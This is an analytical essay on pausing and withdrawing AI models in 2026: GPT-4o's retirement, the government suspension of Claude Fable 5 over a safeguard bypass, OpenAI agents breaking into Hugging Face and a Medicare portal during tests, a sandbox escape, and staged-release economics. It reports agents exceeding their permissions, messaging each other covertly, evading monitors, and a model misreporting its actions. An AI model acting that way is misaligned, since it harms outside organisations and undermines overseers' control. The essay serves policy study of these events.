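Not all the claims concern GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes conversations from January to April 2026, which continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A trial could establish what ChatGPT told one person and whether it contributed to a death, but would not show how often this happens.

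### Removing a model that people loved

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. After their protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

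OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates how attached people were, because most users could no longer choose it. If 5 per cent of users had access, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be one in 50 of those with access. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. One woman told the BBC that she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own copies.

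OpenAI withdrew the April update after five days, while users were complaining about the update itself. When it removed GPT-4o in August 2025, the model had been in ChatGPT for 15 months, and users protested against the removal. The comparison is imperfect, because the April version was unusually grating, but it fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment. The resistance came from users, possibly including some whom the model was harming, whereas with Robodebt it came from officials who wanted the savings. The users' loss was real, so the late withdrawal itself did some harm. If the Wan complaint is accurate, the delay also did harm, because GPT-4o gave the advice described in the complaint in January and February 2026, when it was in ChatGPT only because OpenAI had reversed the removal.

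OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give in. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI made later models warmer before it retired GPT-4o, which probably made the second removal easier. The added warmth need not bring back the harm. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of replies, and approving replies distorted people's judgement about as much in a machine-like tone as in a friendly one. A successor could therefore be friendly and still disagree with its users, though this might not satisfy people who miss GPT-4o for its approval rather than its warmth.

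## Claude Fable 5: a released model suspended by government order

OpenAI chose when to withdraw GPT-4o, but in June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

### One day to stop, 19 days to restart

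Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the public and had strong safeguards, including filters, which are small AI systems that detect and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. The dates and times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and from Anthropic.

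| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both versions |
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a way round the safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
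| 26 June | The government lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call. California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, and Australia's government took years to stop Robodebt. Restarting Fable 5 took 19 days.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

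The order, which took effect immediately, required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both versions for all users. An IP address is a fair guide to which country a user is in, but it doesn't show their citizenship.

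Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic in breach of the order. If, for example, 10 million foreign nationals used Fable 5 and a new check correctly identified 99 per cent of them, the other 100,000 would still have had access without the licence the order required.

A breaker with no partial setting can only stop everything. Fable 5 had filters that sorted requests by subject, and Anthropic could make them stricter, but it had no setting that sorted people by nationality. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but it already had a list of approved partners, and it was restored first through a similar list. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter of 26 June exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government could probably have included the same exemption in the first order, since Anthropic already knew who its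 partners were.

### Whether it was a false trip

Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own older and smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, the order stopped a harmless system. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and ran these tests itself.

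Independent researchers mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the suspension. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Many of the signers use such models in their work, so they had the knowledge to judge the suspension but also an interest in ending it.

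The government considered the danger more serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

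Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully resolve this. It suggests that what got through the gap in the safeguards was harmless, but the safeguards were there to keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

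The dispute is about whether a small gap is a sign of larger ones. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of answer, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal bypass. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a discovery would still be consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people each trying for an hour would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one. Anthropic accepts that somebody will probably find a universal bypass eventually, and relies on monitoring to catch the people who use it.

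The government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

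On the public evidence, the reported bypass did not justify a worldwide shutdown, and the way the shutdown ended supports this. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If officials feared that any gap could expose Mythos's abilities, closing one gap should not have reassured them much. They may have cared more about Anthropic's cooperation. In his final letter, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

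A brief halt would be easier to defend. Officials had received an alarming report from a company that is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, and they could not know that night how much the bypass exposed. But Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. CAISI could have checked that claim within days, under a rule that service would resume if the claim proved true.

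Members of Congress criticised the lack of any such rule. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about Claude Mythos 5 and its sister version (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They asked what evidence and thresholds he had used, whether he had tested other models against the same standard, what would bring the models back and who would decide. At the July hearing Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, called the enforcement ad hoc. Kessler said no other department had carried out a review and that the law did not require one.

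### A stricter filter

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The original filters already blocked many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, because a wide safety margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic widened that margin to get Fable 5 back into service, but has not said by how much. If the new filter wrongly blocks one more request in 200, a service that handles 10 million coding requests a day would block 50,000 more harmless requests daily.

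When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so after a false alarm the user usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users also complained after the restart that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions. The newsletter that published it discloses that its founder sits on Amazon's board. The filter Anthropic described covers cybersecurity, so those refusals may have had another cause.

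The order also changed how a competitor released its models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release of its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to a small group of partners. It released them more widely in July.

### Deployment corrections: a plan made beforehand

Three years earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described how a developer could prepare for dangers that appear after release. The plan assumes that the developer still controls access to the model, which it no longer does once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model). The paper lists five kinds of measure, from mild to drastic. The last column applies them to Fable 5.

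| Measure | Examples | Likely effect on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | block one account, or admit only approved customers | would have kept known partners in service |
| Limits on frequency | cap the number of requests per hour | would have slowed attackers without stopping them |
| Limits on abilities | filter answers, restrict how far the model acts alone | close to the remedy that ended the suspension |
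| Limits on uses | forbid high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | bans by contract would not have deterred attackers |
| Shutdown | withdraw the model, switch it off or destroy it | removed the danger and all the benefits |

A developer can combine these measures. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, a program suspends access for everyone except a short list of essential customers.

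That example also shows how hard it is to choose which sign to measure. The fault at first affects 15 per cent of answers, but only a tenth of those reach a person who could complain, since other programs receive the rest. Complaints can cover at most 1.5 per cent of all answers. If the 3 per cent threshold is a share of all answers, the breaker trips only after the fault has spread to 30 per cent of answers, and only if every affected person complains.

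O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, and the Fable 5 order departed from their plan at each one.

**Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets a threshold for using each measure and records who may order it. Customers whose work is critical to safety arrange a fallback. Some of this preparation had taken place. US and British officials had helped to test the safeguards, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected. But a presidential order of 2 June had given agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary review of new models, and when Amazon called, the government and Anthropic had not agreed on a threshold for withdrawing a model.

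Staff monitor for signs of danger, including reports from outside testers such as Amazon's, and separate real incidents from false alarms before anyone acts. Anthropic and the government each did this and reached opposite conclusions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

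**Execution.** The team judges how serious the incident is, then contains it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for a shutdown, so that a false alarm does little damage. The government's defence is that it tried a gentler course first. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But officials could have ordered a stricter filter instead of a ban by nationality. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which stayed in service.

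**Follow-up** means that outsiders test the repair before the model returns and the developer works out what it missed. In this case, CAISI tested the new filter, but the government and Anthropic negotiated the terms of the restart in private, so other developers learned little about the conditions for restoring a suspended model.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for bypasses. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. The scale would give companies and officials a shared measure, but it does not yet include a score at which a model should be taken out of service, and the companies drafting it would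 be rating their own products.

Companies have reasons to set that score too high. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who withdraws a model loses money and reputation, and also loses customers to less careful rivals. This is an argument for giving the power to an outside body. Anthropic supports this in principle and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

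### Who can withdraw a model in December 2026

The European Union has such a process. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore limit a model without withdrawing it entirely, although evaluations and talks with the provider would probably take much longer than a day.

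The US federal government still relies on the power it used in June, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a confidential letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. But it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users never see the model's weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. That argument is weak, according to the essay, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt finished software, even though people can take it apart to recover its design.

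A company that uses AI for legal work sued over the order on 23 June, while the suspension was in force. In November, a new export rule extended the controls to remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and some other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers computing power, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export. Kessler has told Congress that his bureau still has tools to limit the spread of models whose developers bypass the voluntary review.

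*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Both rely mainly on disclosure and fines rather than a power to order a model out of service.

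Several federal proposals would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Developers would have to build in the means to carry out such orders, and defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

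That bill might not have covered Fable 5. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system offered to customers only if the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and Amazon's researchers may well have been doing that kind of testing.

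## AI agents: the unauthorised actions of 2026 and the pauses that followed

The House bill's exclusion for structured testing matters because some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests. These incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Some agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were still training, testing or using only in-house got into other organisations' computers without being told to. Meta has reported the same of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

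### When the harm began and who noticed

The worst attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skill broke into its systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents attacking over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the attack.

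| Incident | Harm began | Developer knew | Detection lag | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed it on 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic's test incidents | April | by 30 July | up to 4 months | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
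| Queries to an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | about 18 minutes | OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September |

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the Medicare dates. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medicine spending opened private files on the portal as well as public ones. Australian authorities said it reached no personal data. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its agents' past activity and told the government 30 days later, 84 days after the incident happened. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic may have known about its own incidents well before it disclosed them, so four months is an upper limit.

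Nine days is a generous count for the Hugging Face attack, because there were earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation and made repairs, but the team's leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

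If the alert of 27 June counts as recognition, OpenAI recognised the danger two weeks before the attack and took 22 days to begin stopping the test. The restart on 7 July was probably the most damaging mistake. Like AECL after the Tyler accidents, the security team repaired the faults it had found and put the system back into use, while another team held information that might have changed the decision. In September OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

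### Why staged release gave no protection

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no outside users, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so a staged rollout did not apply. The number of users also matters little when an agent can reach other people's computers by itself, because it can harm people who are not customers and do not even know it exists.

OpenAI had also put its strongest safeguards at the last stage, release to customers. To measure the models' full hacking skill, it switched off the filters used in customers' versions. Its programs that scanned agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble already covered many training runs and most in-house coding work, but not the hacking tests. In later trials, a model's tendency to attack the systems around it fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, so customers would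 probably have received a much safer version than the one tested.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company probably improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, in which case this test would overstate how well they would detect a different one.

Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the danger either. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A group of 1,200 contains 719,400 pairs of agents that could interact, and single-agent tests cover none of those interactions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the size of a group can change how its agents behave.

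A developer could still use staging earlier, by starting a risky test with ten agents for an hour and adding more only if the monitors detect no problems. Some group effects would appear only at the larger stages, but the staff would be looking for them by then.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI made all of the following pauses on its own decision.

| What OpenAI stopped | Condition for restarting | Last reported status |
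|---|---|---|
| In-house use of a model built for long tasks | repairs and better monitoring | limited use resumed in July |
| Research runs that could execute code or use online tools | a separate safety check for each kind of work | many runs with the Astra model still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models meant for release | safer research environments and wider monitoring | ended after two weeks |
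| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | more evidence of aligned behaviour | restarted on 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | confirmation of a repair, then more attacks by test teams | restarted on 1 October |

NDTV Profit reported the pause of in-house use. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the restart of the largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026). IANS reported the condition for ending the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

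On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next main model, which it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

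Outsiders could check some of the restart conditions more easily than others. "More evidence of alignment" has no threshold, so OpenAI could declare it met at any time. The September condition specified a repair and a kind of test, although OpenAI again judged the result.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By December, its main training pauses had ended. It had deactivated the research model from July and said it would not resume training the one involved in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research and in-house use as well as public release, so it applies to research models like the one from July.

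### An alert in minutes, a stop in hours

In August OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity. This is a sound default because the activity stops if staff are still unsure, whereas at OpenAI in June, and for years with Robodebt, the system was left running while there was doubt.

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. According to Mediafax, the alert came about 15 minutes after the agent first contacted the chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the training run should then have stopped automatically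 but did not. Someone stopped it by hand after about two and a half hours.

In the timing condition, *L* was about 18 minutes, far shorter than the nine days in July, and *D* + *S* was more than two hours. The queries did little harm, but an attack like July's could have progressed far in that time. A wider search also found similar cases whose seriousness the monitors had underestimated. Staff had sometimes assumed that an agent had failed to get out because it had failed to find what it wanted.

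A company can test its automatic stop before an incident by triggering it on a harmless run and timing how long the run takes to stop. Even 30 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a stop that fails one time in ten, by the rule of three, so the drills need to be frequent.

OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the pause from the day of the incident, although OpenAI announced the wider halt only on 25 September. The company also moved this work into offline environments, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This interlock doesn't depend on anyone answering an alert.

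Outside checks have lagged behind OpenAI's reported repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

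### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests did stop one model before release. In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows what people want. It was also less honest with users about what it had done, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

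OpenAI's testers could catch this fault because it occurred often enough in a single agent to show up during a test. They also had a test for it, whereas they had none for sycophancy in April 2025.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest hacking tasks, with forbidden targets placed within reach. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The next version did worse on alignment, though not necessarily on that test. A clean result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer has to repeat the whole set of tests for every update.

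Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and avoiding "laziness", where the model stops at the first difficulty. A stricter limit would make models stop more often when they could safely have continued, which is a kind of false trip. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not said publicly what it meant by staying within scope. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem might leave its cause in place.

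### For and against voluntary pauses

A company can halt its own training within hours without a new law, but a regulator may first have to wait for the company's evidence, as California's DMV did with Cruise. During the September pause in training, the test teams also found real flaws.

The cost is hard to judge from outside. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI says that running its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and that its research has also been delayed.

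The usual argument against pausing is that rivals would carry on. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if it could not control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. President Trump made a similar argument about countries in September. Arab News reported him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

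This is a serious objection to a year-long pause. It is much weaker against two weeks spent repairing a known fault, because a lead that can be lost in two weeks is very small. A company that skips the repair also risks another attack, and Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI over the first. The difficult case is between these, when a developer finds a fault it does not know how to repair and cannot say how long the pause will last. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

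A second objection is that the company decides when the danger has passed. Barez welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices should not depend on a voluntary process alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks talk of slowing down distracts from the need for government-led regulation. Baronchelli compared releasing an unsafe agent to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and wants companies to slow deployment but continue research.

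The events of July support the demand for outside checks, particularly on restarts. Once OpenAI understood what its agents had done, it quickly stopped a great deal of work. Its worst decision was to resume the tests on 7 July, and an outsider with access to the May observations might have objected. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing. That requirement would have closed the gap in July's monitoring, but it would not by itself oblige a developer to stop.

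### Breakers for groups of agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and nuclear safety to the problem. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, co-wrote its handbook. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the dangerous states that could lead to those losses, and then write a constraint to prevent each state.

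One dangerous state is a mismatch between a model's real abilities and its safeguards. The first constraint, which works like an interlock, is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. A further constraint, which works like a breaker, sets out how the company must respond if a mismatch arises anyway. To detect a mismatch, the company would have to measure the gap between what a model can do and what its safeguards can withstand. That gap is much harder to measure than a share price, and in July OpenAI discovered it only through the attack.

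Carlucci and colleagues also compared developers' published safety plans with what a complete control system would need, and listed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The plans named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model, although they gave one body the power to widen a model's use. Another concern was a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how fast agents act. If each agent takes one action every ten seconds, for example, 1,200 agents take 216,000 actions in half an hour.

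The analysis describes an imaginary typical company, based on public documents. A real company may have someone in charge of pauses without saying so publicly, and other analysts would draw up a different list. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Nenad Tomasev and colleagues proposed in 2025 that markets in which AI agents trade with one another should have trading halts, as stock exchanges do. The obvious triggers are sudden changes in price or in the number of trades, but a better one would distinguish a busy day from a runaway loop, such as the reselling in the 2010 flash crash.

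In an invented example, 1,000 agents buy and sell computing time. On a normal day they make 10,000 trades and their customers use 5,000 hours of it.

| Day | Trades | Hours used | Trades per hour used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Busy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Reselling loop | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |

A breaker that trips at five trades per hour of computing time used would stop only the loop, while one that trips at 15,000 trades would needlessly stop the market on the busy day. When the breaker trips, it should block new trades but let agents complete those already agreed, or some customers will have paid for computing time they never receive. If agents know the threshold, the magnet effect could also appear, and faster than on any stock exchange.

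Agents that should be working separately, as in OpenAI's tests, normally send each other no messages, so the best sign is simply the first message between them. A breaker could trip at that message with few false trips.

Simulations offer only indirect evidence for these ideas. In the simulated stock market described earlier, halts kept some mistaken orders out, but this is weak evidence of how AI agents would react to a rule they know. Baronchelli's finding about group size suggests that a threshold chosen in a trial with ten agents could be wrong for a thousand. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during in-house use, new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. The replay tested whether monitors detect one model's misconduct. A test of a market halt would need hundreds of agents trading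 under a rule they had time to learn, and a second run of the same market without the halt.

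## How fast to release when some harms cannot be undone

A circuit breaker prevents further harm but cannot repair harm already done. California's DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road, for example, but could not undo the pedestrian's injuries. When damage lasts, the number of people exposed before the stop matters as much as how quickly the stop comes. Economists who have modelled how fast to release a technology in this situation reach different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

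### A worked example

An invented technology brings benefits worth 10 in each period of full use. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case each period of full use also does lasting damage worth 100. Partial use brings benefits and damage in proportion. In the first of two periods, a regulator allows a share *x* of full use. If the technology is harmful, this first stage reveals it with probability *d*, which is 5*x* up to a maximum of 1. In the second period, the regulator withdraws the technology if the harm has appeared and otherwise allows full use. The expected value is

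−10*x* + 8 − 18(1 − *d*).

The first term covers the first stage, with benefits of 10*x* and expected damage of 0.2 × 100*x* = 20*x*. The 8 is the expected second-period benefit from the case where the technology is harmless (0.8 × 10). The last term is the expected loss from missing a harm. Full use of a harmful technology brings 10 in benefits and 100 in damage, a net loss of 90, and multiplying by the 0.2 probability that the technology is harmful gives 18.

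| First stage | Chance of revealing a harm | Value if the regulator releases unless it sees harm | Value if the regulator may also give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −10 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | −2 | −1 |
| 15% | 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 100% | −2 | −2 |

Up to 20 per cent use, each extra percentage point adds 0.1 to expected damage but also raises the chance of catching a harm by 5 percentage points, which reduces expected damage by 0.9. Beyond 20 per cent, more use adds expected damage without improving the chance of catching a harm. The best first stage is therefore 20 per cent.

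In the last column, the regulator can abandon the technology when the evidence is too weak. Abandoning it is worth 0 if nobody has used it. Full use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, since the damage would be ten times the benefit. After a clean first stage at 10 per cent use, the chance of harm is still 11 per cent, so the regulator abandons the technology anyway and the test has led to a loss of 1 without changing the decision. A first stage has to exceed 12.5 per cent use to be better than never releasing the technology.

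These results depend heavily on *d*. If only full use were certain to reveal the harm, so that *d* equalled *x*, no first stage would be worthwhile. If time alone revealed the harm, even if no one used the technology, the regulator could wait one period and then release it safely, a strategy that would be worth 8.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumed that people learn about a new technology's risks only as time passes. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. People may later discover that the new technology has harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's power. The timing of any disaster does not depend on how many sectors have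 switched, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming.

In one numerical example, the new technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If it did, half of the sectors that had switched to the technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

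If the technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its power to do damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with very large later gains. By the model's formula, the first sectors should still adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

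The numbers of years are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assumed that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing at first. A technology that was much better from the beginning would justify an earlier start.

Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a separate tax for each sector or, where that is impractical, a ban on its use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster has fallen.

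The weak point is the assumption that learning doesn't depend on use, which they say they made mostly for simplicity. The assumption is reasonable for flaws that researchers can find in a laboratory, but it would have been wrong for the RotaShield vaccine, because nobody would have learned more about its effect on infants' bowels while it went unused.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm can be discovered only through use. The chance of discovering it equals the level of use as a fraction of full use. With the payoffs in the paper's worked example, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow the technology only if the chance of harm were below 10 per cent. A regulator who can learn from use and stop it should allow full use immediately if the chance is up to about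 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

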